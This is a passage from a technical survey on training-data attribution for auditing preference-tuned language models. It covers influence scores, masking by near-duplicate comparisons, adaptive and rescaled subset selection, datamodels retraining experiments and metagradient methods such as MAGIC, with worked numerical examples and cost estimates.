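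Here the copies also hide one another in a second way. Each copy that agrees makes the label less surprising, which shrinks the residuals $\sigma(-m)$ of the others. Unlike the upsets that mattered most on the leaderboard, duplicated comparisons therefore rank low by influence score, even when they are the only reason for a behaviour.

### Selecting the most influential subset

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, studied the general problem. Let $\phi(\hat\theta)$ be any quantity computed from the trained parameters, such as the prediction for one test example, and let $\hat\theta_{-S}$ be the parameters after retraining without $S$. The task is to find

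$$S_{\text{opt},k}=\arg\max_{|S|\le k}\ \big[\phi(\hat\theta_{-S})-\phi(\hat\theta)\big].$$

If $\phi$ is minus the behaviour score, the support size is the smallest $k$ for which this maximum corresponds to a score below the threshold. Solving the problem for every $k$ would therefore give the support size. A close variant of the problem is NP-hard even for linear regression, so researchers rely on shortcuts, usually scoring every example once and taking the top $k$.

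Hu and colleagues proved that this shortcut can fail in linear regression, for three reasons. The first is that influence scores leave out the factor $1/(1-h_i)$, where $h_i$ is an example's leverage, so they can miss even the single most influential example.

Dividing by $1-h_i$ fixes that, but the corrected scores can still pick the wrong set because of what the paper calls amplification. If the data contain $c$ copies of an example with leverage $h$, then removing all of them has

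$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. For the two far points this ratio is 12, and it grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. A cluster of duplicates can therefore be the most influential set even if each member ranks below some unrelated outlier.

The third reason is cancellation, in which removing either of two examples alone has a large effect, but removing both has a smaller one. A ranking lists both, even though removing the second undoes part of the effect of removing the first.

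In the 22-point example, the ranking is correct. The far points come first, and removing them and refitting turns the slope negative, whatever the sum predicted. Huang, Burt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a failure without a re-run, the estimate wrongly reports that no small set exists, and refitting protects against this. In a failure with a re-run, removing the nominated examples and refitting doesn't change the conclusion either.

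Both kinds occur in realistic data. In one simulation, 1,000 points followed a downward trend, but ten distant points pulled the overall slope up to 0.52. Removing those ten changed the slope to −0.99. When the one-pass methods were used to find the ten points with the most influence on the slope, they selected a mixture of distant and ordinary points, and removing these left the slope positive.

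The same thing happened with gene activity in 65,539 mouse brain cells. Removing 172 cells was enough to change the sign of the association between two genes, but the one-pass methods failed to reverse it even when they could remove 656. They also failed on a sample of 340 house sales, in which three houses with swimming pools determined the sign of the relation between pool area and price. (The researchers had thinned the house data so that three sales made up about 1% of it.)

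The Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, later used to find the two votes on Chatbot Arena, was one of the methods that failed. Its failure is a reason to doubt that MT-bench is as robust as it appears, but not to doubt the Chatbot Arena result, because a refit confirmed the effect of those two votes.

### Scoring again after each removal

Hu and colleagues analysed an adaptive remedy, which removes the top-ranked example, retrains, scores all the remaining examples again, and repeats. In the 22-point example, the second far point's influence score rises from 0.062 to 0.208 once the first is removed. They proved that this method solves the cancellation case for pairs, provided the most influential single example belongs to the best pair.

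In their experiments, re-scoring also beat one-pass ranking at every subset size they tried. The experiments covered a regression on concrete strength, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. Huang, Burt and colleagues found that re-scoring identified a set of examples whose removal changed the conclusion in all their real datasets. They could make the version that uses the exact effect of removing each single example fail only by arranging the data adversarially.

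But the adaptive method never restores a point it has removed, so it can overestimate the support size. Adding a 23rd point to the example, at $x=1$, $y=20$, makes the slope 0.950. Removing the new point alone lowers the slope by 0.087, and removing one far point alone lowers it by 0.041, so the method removes the new point first. It then removes a far point, which brings the slope to 0.75. The best pair to remove was the two far points, which would have brought the slope to 0.476. For a threshold of 0.5, the true support size is two, but the adaptive method reports three.

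Konrad and Kuschnig avoid this problem for regressions with a single coefficient of interest. They start with a guess $\eta$ at the largest achievable effect, score each point by $x_ir_i+\eta x_i^2$, and take the top $k$. They then compute the effect of removing that set and use it as the next guess. The second term raises the scores of points whose removal shrinks the denominator. The procedure provably ends at the set of size $k$ whose removal has the largest effect, and it never needed more than six rounds in their timing tests.

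Exact answers made it possible to check how well re-scoring does on real data. In seven trials of microcredit, re-scoring usually came close to the largest possible effect but often chose different households. In a trial from Mongolia, it made a poor choice at one step, and its results stayed well short of the best from then on. The exact method relies on the simple ratio above, which neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor a neural network has.

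For a language model, the computation needed for re-scoring is the larger obstacle. On a regression with 75,000 points and 50 variables, Huang, Burt and colleagues needed 0.03 seconds for one-pass influence scores and only about a minute for the adaptive version. But removing 40 comparisons one at a time from a language model's tuning set takes 200 training runs, with five seeds at each step to average out retraining noise. Removing them in batches would take fewer runs, though a batch chosen from a single ranking can again miss duplicates.

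### Correcting the scores instead

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, looked for something nearly as fast as plain influence scores. They divide each example's score by $1-h_i$ and then add the scores up as before. For logistic regression the leverage is

$$h_i=\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the fitted probability and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The formula carries over directly to Bradley–Terry scores, with $x_i$ as the vector that marks the winner and the loser.

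The correction changes the predicted order for D, the newcomer in the leaderboard example, which had won three of four matches against B and led by 1.10. Each win has an influence score of 0.33, so the plain sum predicts that D would still lead by 0.10 without any of its wins. Each match has a leverage of one quarter, so the correction divides each score by 0.75. This raises the scores to 0.44 and puts D behind by 0.23. The corrected order is right, but the estimate understates the gap, because the fitted score of a model with one defeat and no wins has no lower limit.

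Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on logistic regressions for two-way classification of images, sounds and emails, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. They compared predictions with actual refits in scatter plots but gave no single figure for the improvement. The rescaled estimates were close to the true effects in nearly every case, while plain influence scores were typically too small. In the task of telling cats from dogs, plain scores also ranked the removal sets in the wrong order. The two methods agreed when examples far outnumbered parameters or when regularisation was strong. Large networks usually have more parameters than their tuning sets have comparisons, which suggests that the correction would matter for them, but the experiments included no networks trained end to end.

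In another test, the researchers added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training data. Plain scores underestimated how much the copy changed the prediction for the test image, and rescaled scores were much closer. Rescaling might similarly help an auditor who is looking for one planted comparison.

Rescaling does not solve the problem of duplicates, because the scores are still added together. For the two far points they predict 0.64, the same as the sum of the exact single effects. The paper's accuracy guarantee assumes that different examples pull the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, but copies pull them in the same direction. In the 22-point example, the guarantee covers at most 0.6 removals, so it does not cover removing even one point.

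Heo and colleagues add a term for every pair of examples in the set. The term is large when the two examples shift the parameters in ways that affect the target similarly. In tests on six combinations of dataset and model, scores with these terms ranked groups of examples much more accurately than plain influence scores did. Using them to choose instruction data for the open language model Llama-3.1-8B gave the best results on five of seven tasks, while choosing by plain influence did worse than choosing at random.

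However, their correction does not fix masking in every case, because it accounts for curvature in the quantity being explained but keeps the first-order estimate of how the parameters move. In the 22-point example, that quantity is the slope itself, which has no curvature, so the extra term is zero and the prediction stays at 0.74.

### Copies add weight without adding evidence

Duplicates also change what a model learns. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) borrowed a test from voting theory, in which adding a copy of one candidate should not change who wins. Their copies are near-identical answers, such as the same reply with one adjective replaced by a synonym. A developer learns little new about people's preferences from such an answer, so adding it should leave the learned scores almost unchanged. They proved that the standard way of fitting a reward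 model fails this test.

This happens because, when annotators disagree, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the data, and copies change that average. In an invented example, three descriptions of Paris focus on romance, art and food. Annotators prefer romance to food 85% of the time, art to romance 60% of the time, and art to food 60% of the time. If each answer counts as a draw against itself, romance averages 58% and art 57%. Adding a second, near-identical description about romance gives art another opponent that it usually beats. Art's average rises to 57.5% and romance's falls to 56%, so art now ranks first even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

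Procaccia and colleagues saw a similar reversal in neural reward models trained on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and judged them while playing several types of annotator. Adding clones moved the highest average reward from romance to art.

Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. With three answers at corners of a unit square, the one at $(1,1)$ has a weight of 0.375. After someone adds a near-copy at $(0.9,1)$, the original has a weight of 0.025 and the copy 0.395, so their combined weight is only slightly more than the original's was. The weighted method provably passes the test, and it kept the rewards for the three topics stable in the Paris experiment. However, the proof assumes many comparisons for every pair of answers, while real tuning sets often have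 only one. How common harmful clones are in practice is still an open question.

A count of supporting comparisons can therefore mislead an audit in both directions. Ten copies of one annotator's judgement protect a behaviour well against the loss of any one row of data, but not at all against that judgement being wrong.

### Five ways to measure redundancy

No single number captures redundancy fully, so the five measures below cover different aspects of it. Only the first has a record of use on human preference data.

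#### Verified support size

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the collection of sets that an auditor has actually removed, and $\hat B(D\setminus S)$ the average behaviour score over the retraining runs without $S$. The verified support size is

$$\hat k=\min\{\,|S| : S\in\mathcal{T},\ \hat B(D\setminus S)<\tau\,\}.$$

The measure is 2 for a positive slope in the 22-point example if the auditor has tried removing both far points. The leaderboard study used this measure on Chatbot Arena votes. It is only an upper limit, and it has the same value for 40 unrelated comparisons as for 40 copies of one.

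#### Share of the top k

Let $a_i$ be the influence score of comparison $i$ on the behaviour if it supports the behaviour, and zero otherwise. With the contributions sorted from largest to smallest,

$$C_k=\frac{a_1+\dots+a_k}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

Economists use the same ratio to describe how much a few firms dominate a market. If four comparisons contribute 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, then $C_1$ is 97%. In a large dataset, many tiny errors can add up and hide such a concentration. If five comparisons contribute 0.1 each and 10,000 irrelevant ones have spurious scores of 0.0001 each, the five make up only a third of the total. Masking also distorts the ratio, because it shrinks the scores of duplicates. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes a related weakness of one-pass rankings, which fill the top places with near-duplicates and count the same evidence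 repeatedly.

#### Effective number of examples

This measure uses all the contributions at once:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

Four equal contributions give 4, while contributions of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.06. Ecologists use the formula to count effective species, and survey statisticians use it to find the effective size of a weighted sample. Four copies of one comparison also give 4, so the measure does not detect duplication.

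The effective number also doesn't estimate the support size. In the leaderboard example where A narrowly led B, the votes behind the lead were A's 88 wins and B's 13 losses. Their influence scores give an effective number of about 45, but removing two of B's losses reversed the order.

#### Separate sources that each suffice

Divide the comparisons suspected of causing a behaviour into sources $G_1,\dots,G_r$, such as annotators, vendors or clusters of similar prompts. Then count the sources that can sustain the behaviour without the others:

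$$R=\#\Big\{\,j : \bar B\Big(D\setminus\bigcup_{i\neq j}G_i\Big)\ge\tau\Big\}.$$

Suppose three vendors supplied comparisons about refusing to help with lock-picking, and the threshold is a refusal rate of 50%. The auditor retrains three times, each time keeping only a different vendor's share of these comparisons, and finds refusal rates of 85%, 82% and 30%. Two of the shares are each enough to keep the rate above the threshold, so $R=2$. If removing more data never strengthens the behaviour, then ending it by removing these comparisons requires removing at least one from each of those two vendors. $R$ is therefore a lower limit on how many of these comparisons must be removed. None of the other measures provides such a limit, but it doesn't cover removals from the rest of the data.

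The count depends on how the auditor draws the boundaries. Two vendors who bought prompts from the same supplier are not really separate, and $R$ can be zero for a behaviour with plenty of backup. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, describe such a case, in which a model answers correctly only if its training data include at least one member of every one of several groups. If $z_j$ is 1 when example $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, the outcome is

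$$v=\prod_{h}\Big[1-\prod_{j\in G_h}(1-z_j)\Big].$$

Suppose a model refuses to help with lock-picking because it learned that lock-picking is a kind of burglary and that it should refuse to help with burglary. Any one of three comparisons is enough to teach the first lesson, and any one of 900 others is enough to teach the second. Neither group produces the refusal alone, so $R=0$. But the refusal survives the loss of any two comparisons, and removing all three in the smaller group ends it. Heidari and colleagues learn structures like this from the results of training on many random subsets. On a synthetic reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, their method needed results from 512 subsets, which would mean a lot of retraining for a large model.

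#### Near-duplicate count

The cheapest measure needs no training at all. For a similarity measure $s$ and a cut-off $c$,

$$d_i=\#\{\,j\neq i : s(i,j)\ge c\,\}.$$

Developers of web-scale text datasets use counts of this kind to remove repeated pages. If nine of 12 lock-picking comparisons are rewordings of one prompt and its answers, each of the nine has a count of eight, and the set holds at most four independent judgements. For comparisons, $s$ should cover the prompt, both answers and the label, since two comparisons with identical text but opposite labels cancel each other out.

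Similar wording doesn't reliably show that two examples have similar effects. The 900 comparisons about burglary may support refusals about locks without being worded like them. An alternative is to compare how two examples shift the parameters, as the pairwise term of Heo and colleagues does, but this requires computing gradients.

Counting near-duplicates is most useful before scoring. The auditor can then group them, remove each group as a unit, and retrain. In the 22-point example, removing the far points together shows their full effect of 1.364 in a single refit.

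## Retraining image and text classifiers to find the examples a prediction needs

When a network trains in seconds, researchers can remove data and retrain it thousands of times, which averages out most of the retraining noise. *Datamodels*, from 2022, is still the fullest study of this kind. It used image classifiers and involved no preference tuning, but it measured support sizes directly for 300 predictions.

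Ilyas and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as dogs and aeroplanes. Their network was small enough to train on half of the training images in 17 seconds on one graphics processor. They trained about four million networks across CIFAR-10 and a second dataset of satellite photographs.

### From random halves to a set worth removing

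They began by training 300,000 networks, each on a different random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. For every test image they recorded each network's margin, which here means its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin is positive when the network is right. Recording only whether each network was right would have given them less information, because for over 30% of the test images the networks were either all correct or all wrong.

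Next, for each test image, they fitted a formula that predicts the margin from which training images were present:

$$g(S')=\theta_0+\sum_{j\in S'}\theta_j.$$

Here $S'$ is the set of training images that a network saw, and the weight $\theta_j$ is how much including image $j$ adds to the margin. Each test image has its own 50,000 weights, but the same pool of networks can be used to fit the weights for every test image, since every trained network can classify all of them. The fit includes a penalty on large weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. A fit to 10,000 networks with the penalty gave better predictions than a fit to 300,000 networks without it.

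On new random halves of the training set, the margins predicted by a plain sum had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per half.

According to the formula, the best $k$ images to remove are the ones with the largest weights. This is the same rule as in the leaderboard search, but here the weights come from retraining instead of a derivative.

Finally, the researchers checked the suggestions on 300 random test images. For each one, they removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280 training images, trained 20 networks without each set, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. When they removed exactly that many images and retrained, the networks got only 67% of the test images wrong on average. Enlarging each set by a fifth raised this to 92%, so they reported the enlarged sizes.

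### How few images a prediction needed

About half of the 300 test images had an estimated support of 250 training images or fewer. (The paper's introduction gives 200, which may be the figure before the enlargement.) The estimate was below 100 for over a quarter of the test images, and below 40, or 0.08% of the training set, for a fifth.

The training images with the largest weights usually looked like the test image, and some were near copies. Crowd workers compared each CIFAR-10 test image with its ten highest-weighted training images. For about 10% of the test images, most workers found at least one training image from the same scene. So a small support can simply mean that the training set contains nearly the same picture.

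The same search worked much less well when it ranked training images by their similarity to the test image inside a trained network, by influence scores, or by TracIn, which compares the two images' gradients at several points during training. Even the best of these needed over 600 removals to flip a fifth of the test images, while the datamodels needed 40. The influence scores covered only the network's last layer, though, so the comparison is not a fair test of newer versions that cover the whole network.

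This gap shows how loose an upper limit can be. An auditor with only the older methods would have reported that the most fragile fifth of predictions could survive the loss of several hundred images. Each confirmed set would have been genuine but about 15 times too large. Retraining tests only the set that was removed, so a better search might reduce the figure of 40 by another factor of 15. For the 8% of test images that failed the final check, the reported size isn't even an upper limit.

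Support size also depends on the training procedure. When the researchers removed the same sets and trained a larger network, ResNet-18, the datamodels still predicted the effects, but less accurately. Supports measured on one language model may similarly apply only partly to another model trained on the same comparisons.

### Wrong labels compared with missing images

Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the experiment with wrong labels. For each of the 300 test images, they found the incorrect class that networks scored highest on average. They gave that label to the highest-weighted training images and trained 20 networks on each altered dataset. For half of the test images, 35 wrong labels were enough to flip the prediction, about a seventh of the number of removals needed. The logistic regressions of Yang, Xu and Yu, though far simpler, also took about 5 to 8 times as many removals as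 wrong labels to flip a prediction.

Suppose the test image shows a brown dog on grass. Removing the 35 most similar dogs leaves thousands of others, and nothing in the remaining data suggests that a brown dog on grass is a cat. Relabelling the 35 as cats also adds 35 consistent examples of the wrong answer, all close to the test image. Relabelling fewer than 35 might be enough, because the researchers chose the images by how much their removal would matter, and a different set might work better for relabelling.

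With ten image classes, the researchers could choose the most damaging of nine wrong labels, but a comparison has only one wrong label. Other experiments, described later, provide the direct evidence on flipped preference labels.

### Why the size of the random subsets matters

Training on random fractions other than half brings different training images to the top of the ranking. For example, suppose that networks classify a test image correctly if their training data include at least one of five near-copies of it. One copy makes a difference only when the other four are absent. If each training image is present with probability $\alpha$, this happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^4$. The copy's weight is also $(1-\alpha)^4$ if the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

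With random halves, each copy's weight is 1/16. With subsets of 75% it is 1/256, so the copies almost vanish from the ranking, which is masking again. With subsets of 10% it is 0.66, and the copies stand out, but the five weights then add up to 3.3, while removing all five copies from the full data would change the outcome by only 1.

Suppose instead that the correct answer requires three particular training images together. Each one matters only when the other two are present, so its weight is $\alpha^2$, which is 0.56 when subsets contain 75% of the training data and 0.01 when they contain 10%.

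In a simulated regression, Ilyas and colleagues found that large subsets were best for predicting the effect of removing small groups of examples, and small subsets were best for large groups. On CIFAR-10, datamodels from 10% subsets found near-duplicates of some test images that datamodels from 50% subsets missed, and vice versa. The researchers therefore also trained 1.5 million networks on subsets containing 10% of the training set, 750,000 on 20% and 600,000 on 75%.

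Small subsets produce worse networks. Training on a tenth of CIFAR-10 gave 72% accuracy, compared with 93% for the full set. A language model tuned on a tenth of its comparisons might not learn the behaviour in question at all, and the weights would then describe a model that nobody intends to release.

### Flipping the predictions of text classifiers

Yang and colleagues asked the same question about text in 2023, without training a large pool of models. They used logistic regression to sort texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. They represented each text either as word counts or as a list of numbers from BERT, an early language model.

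Like the leaderboard search, their simple algorithm adds training texts to a removal set, strongest influence first, until the summed scores predict that the classification of one test text will flip. The iterative algorithm starts from that set, approximates how the model would change without it, rescores its members, and looks for a smaller set among them. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, after 2.3 passes on average. But it searches only within the first set, so an example that masking kept out can't be added later.

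The table gives the results with BERT features. Percentages are shares of all test texts, and average sizes cover only the texts for which the algorithm found a set.

| Task | Training texts | Set found | Flip confirmed, simple / iterative | Average set size, simple / iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 79% | 76% / 72% | 484 / 303 |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 9% | 9% / 8% | 484 / 135 |
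| Emotions | 9,025 | 83% | 78% / 71% | 524 / 327 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 53% | 49% / 44% | 546 / 239 |
| Tweet sentiment | 18,000 | 90% | 73% / 68% | 858 / 569 |

The paper says that removing a set and retraining almost always flipped the prediction. That is accurate for word-count features, where at least about 90% of the iterative algorithm's sets did so. With BERT features, the share ranged from 91% for film reviews to 76% for tweets. The iterative algorithm found much smaller sets, but somewhat fewer of them flipped the prediction after retraining.

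For about nine in ten essay predictions, both algorithms failed to find a set of training examples whose removal would flip the prediction. This doesn't make those predictions robust, because a set that flips a lower grade exists, though it may be very large. The task was to pick out essays with an "A", which made up a tenth of the data. Removing all the other essays from training would leave only "A" essays, and the classifier would then give every essay an "A". The algorithms missed such sets because they add up first-order scores, which become unreliable for large removals.

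Some sets were much smaller than average. For many test texts, removing a few dozen training texts was enough to change the prediction, and in one case it took only a single film review. The classifier had called a favourable review negative, and the training review responsible was an unfavourable one that had little in common with it except that both mentioned sex and drugs.

Predictions made with more confidence tended to require removing more training examples to flip them, but the relation was loose, and many confident predictions flipped after few removals. A near-tie, like the one at the top of Chatbot Arena, can explain why a few removals flip a prediction with a probability of 51%, but not one with a probability of 90%. An auditor who checks only the uncertain outputs of a tuned model would therefore miss some of the fragile ones.

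The main advantage of this approach is speed. With word counts as input, the simple algorithm took 5 seconds to process all 872 film reviews in the test set, and the iterative one took 4 minutes. But both algorithms rely on a loss with a single minimum, and Yang and colleagues did not try them on a neural network trained end to end.

### Language models retrained many times

Researchers have since retrained language models in similar ways, though on smaller datasets or with fewer runs, and without removing comparisons. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest equivalent to the datamodels experiment in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of these pairs, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 came in groups of five whose answers differed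 by about one word.

Including a record in training lowered the model's loss on that record by an average of 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for those with near-copies. Yet the models reproduced the answers far better for records with near-copies, with a similarity to the true answer of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for unique records. The best-learned records therefore looked the least important when judged one at a time, as expected if near-copies mask each other's influence.

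Meeus and colleagues also found that, for a unique record, the largest influence was on average nine times the second largest, while for a record with near-copies it was only 1.3 times as large. An auditor who sees several nearly equal scores at the top of a ranking should therefore check whether those examples are versions of one another.

Removing single examples is a harder test of influence scores. In the experiment with 2,550 runs of a small language model, *LoRIF* compared the scores with the measured effects of removing each of 50 random examples. The rank correlations were 0.36 and 0.40 for the two methods tested, so the scores carry some information about single examples but predict the exact order of their effects poorly.

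Influence scores were better at finding groups of training examples that matter. In a second experiment, the same researchers ranked 232,585 blocks of text by their influence on a target passage, removed the highest-ranked blocks and retrained the model. Removing 128 blocks raised the model's perplexity on the target, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, by 0.87 on average. Removing 1% of the blocks, 18 times as many, raised it by 2.87, so the 128 highest-ranked blocks accounted for much of the effect. The experiment covered only ten passages, and part of the increase came from the fewer training steps that resulted from training on less text.

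Tests on larger models have been coarser. In *DAUNCE*, Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 examples each, then retrained them without the highest-ranked examples. For mathematics, they removed between 500 and 3,000 examples, and performance fell more when their method chose the examples than when an older method did. For following instructions, the two methods differed clearly only after more than 5,000 examples, a quarter of the data, were removed. Many examples may contribute to the same skill, or neither ranking may have found the few that matter. An auditor can't use removals this large to determine whether a behaviour depends on ten examples.

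Other studies removed fewer examples but had to limit their tests in different ways. In a 2026 experiment, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* retrained models from scratch without the top 20, 50 or 100 examples, but for only four test samples. *GRASP* (2026) used only models with 50 million parameters because its test required retraining on every candidate subset.

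A model retrained without any examples that resemble an output can still produce that output. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers pretrained a model and identified passages that it could complete word for word. They then deleted every training sequence that shared a run of words with those passages and pretrained a new model from scratch, which still completed some of them exactly. Similarly, a model could still refuse to help with lock-picking after being retrained without any comparisons about locks.

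### What a study of preference tuning would cost

Training the 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks on random halves took about 59 GPU-days, or about a week on a machine with eight GPUs. For language models, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) notes that researchers often consider it impractical to train even one extra model to compare against. But an audit of comparisons only has to repeat the preference tuning, which is much shorter than pretraining.

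Suppose one DPO run on a model with 8 billion parameters takes one GPU-hour and costs $2, which is plausible only if the dataset is small and the method trains a small add-on (an adapter) instead of the whole model. Then 300,000 runs would take 34 GPU-years and cost $600,000. At 100 GPU-hours per run, they would cost $60 million.

Checking a single suspected behaviour is far cheaper. The CIFAR-10 procedure trained 20 networks at each of eight set sizes, or 160 runs per test image, which would cost $320 under the first assumption. Published studies have already used dozens of tuned models. *The Value Axis* (2026) trained 50 adapters with DPO on Qwen3-8B, each to prefer a different item, and *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) evaluated 84 models tuned on differently selected preference pairs. None of the 84 scored below its starting model, but an overall score can stay level while a narrow behaviour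 appears or disappears.

Finding the set to remove takes the most compute, and the number of runs needed depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect. If the behaviour score has a standard deviation of $s$ across $m$ runs on random halves of the comparisons, the estimated effect of one comparison has a standard error of about $2s/\sqrt{m}$. If $s$ is 5 percentage points of refusal rate, 1,000 runs give a standard error of about 0.3 points. In a set of 10,000 comparisons, about 450 estimates would exceed two standard errors by chance alone, so the auditor should require about four standard errors, or 1.3 points. Detecting an effect of 0.1 points at that threshold would take 160,000 runs.

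A behaviour that rests on a handful of comparisons is easier to trace, because some of them should have large effects. A thousand runs might then be enough, costing $2,000 under the first assumption. Duplication is again the exception. If any one of ten near-copies is enough to produce the behaviour, a given copy makes a difference only when the other nine are absent. That happens in about one random half out of 512, so 1,000 runs would probably miss its effect. Grouping the copies first, so that each run includes all ten or none, avoids this problem.

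## Predicting how a language model would respond to removed data

Training a model on a thousand random subsets of its data can show which examples matter, but it takes a lot of compute. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead compute an influence score for every training example from a single training run, by differentiating through all of its steps. On a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the scores predicted the effects of deleting random examples almost perfectly. The experiments used images, encyclopedia text and instruction data, not comparisons.

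### Differentiating through a training run

As in the leaderboard search, each training example has a weight $w_i$, normally 1 and 0 after removal, which here multiplies the example's loss during training. If the starting values and the data order stay fixed, the behaviour score of the finished model depends only on the weights, so one can write it as $f(w)$. In terms of the influence scores $\psi_i$, the predicted score after removing a set $S$ is

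$$\hat f(S)=f(\mathbf{1})-\sum_{i\in S}\psi_i,\qquad \psi_i=\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=\mathbf{1}}.$$

The leaderboard formula for $\psi_i$ required inverting the matrix $H$ and assumed that fitting had reached a minimum, but neural network training usually stops before reaching one. MAGIC needs neither the inverse nor the assumption, because it follows the steps taken during training.

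Let $s_t$ be the state of training before step $t$, meaning the parameters and whatever else the optimiser keeps, and let $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$. The calculation starts at the final state $s_T$ and works backwards:

$$\Delta_T=\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_T},\qquad \Delta_t=\Delta_{t+1}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t},\qquad \psi_i=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Delta_{t+1}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w_i}.$$

$\Delta_t$ measures how much a small change in the state at step $t$ would change the final behaviour score. Multiplying $\Delta_{t+1}$ by the effect of an example's weight on step $t$ gives the part of the example's influence that came through that step.

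A model with one parameter, $\theta$, shows how this works and why even exact influence scores can be wrong about a pair of examples. $\theta$ starts at 0, and each step moves it half of the way to an example's target, multiplied by the example's weight. Example A has a target of 4 and moves $\theta$ to 2. Example B then has a target of 0 and moves it back to 1, which is the behaviour score. Working backwards, B's influence is −1 because B lowered $\theta$ by 1. A raised $\theta$ by 2, but the last step halves any earlier change, so A's influence is $2\times0.5=1$. Subtracting each influence from the behaviour score correctly predicts 0 without A and 2 without B. Subtracting both predicts $1-1+1=1$, but the true result without either example is 0, because $\theta$ never moves.

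The backward pass needs every intermediate state, and a large model has too many to store. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* by saving a few states and recomputing the others. For a run of 1,000 steps, their algorithm can save a state every 100 steps, then replay from the last saved state, saving a state every 10 steps, and so on. It then holds about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000, and takes about four times as many training steps as the original run. Replaying gives the same states only if training is deterministic. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom report that the method takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

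### Why training has to be smooth

These derivatives, called metagradients, are often useless for standard training procedures. Engstrom and colleagues found that many were infinite. A first-order prediction works only if training is smooth, meaning roughly that doubling a small change in an example's weight doubles the change in the result.

Small changes can often make training smoother. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside a square root in the update rule of the optimiser, Adam, which kept the metagradients from blowing up. They also found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training were enough to make the rest of the run smooth, though the scores then don't measure the influence of the data used in those first steps. Preference tuning already starts from a trained model, so it may need little adjustment. But an auditor who alters the developer's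 procedure is no longer studying the released model, and should check that the altered version shows the same behaviour.

The behaviour score must also be differentiable, which a refusal rate is not, because each answer is either a refusal or not. An auditor could instead use the average log-probability of a standard refusal over the same 500 prompts. This average can change without a matching change in the refusal rate, so any retraining check should measure the refusal rate itself.

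### How accurate the predictions are

Ilyas and Engstrom measured accuracy with the linear datamodelling score. To compute it, one removes a random subset of the training data, retrains, records the result, and repeats this for many subsets. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true results. With five subsets, it might look like this:

| Subset removed | Predicted loss | True loss | Predicted rank | True rank |
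|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.04 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 2.02 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.04 | 2.05 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.09 | 2.15 | 5 | 5 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\times 2}{5\,(5^2-1)}=0.9.$$

A score of 1 means the order is exactly right, and 0 means it is no better than chance. The score depends only on the order, so a method that underestimated every change tenfold could still score 1. The size of the change also matters when estimating a support size. MAGIC's predictions were close in absolute terms too, while those of the two earlier methods compared, TRAK and EK-FAC, were not of the right order of magnitude.

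In the largest test, the methods predicted the loss on exam questions of Gemma-2B, an open language model from Google, fine-tuned on about 300,000 instruction examples. When a random 1% of the data was removed, MAGIC scored 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. For ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best earlier method about 0.25. The predictions became less accurate as the removed share grew towards 20%, as expected of a first-order estimate.

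The effect of removing data is harder to predict for long training runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a run of 30,518 steps, the quantity that the backward pass carries grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. This compounds to a factor of roughly $10^{59}$, and 45% of the influence scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the growth made the influence scores finite, but their predictions of retraining scored only 0.17 and 0.22, little better than chance.

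By contrast, the method scored between 0.86 and 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps on the larger of the two models. In one test on the smaller model, extending the stretch to 400 steps lowered the score to −0.08, but that test also used smaller batches. The limit varies with the setting, since later work on CIFAR-10 got 0.91 from runs of 2,000 steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), which analyses related methods but not MAGIC, identifies the learning rate and the length of the run as the main sources of error in those methods' approximation.

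This is encouraging when preference tuning is short, as it often is. One pass through 10,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes 157 steps, whereas a million comparisons would take over 15,000.

### This model or the next one

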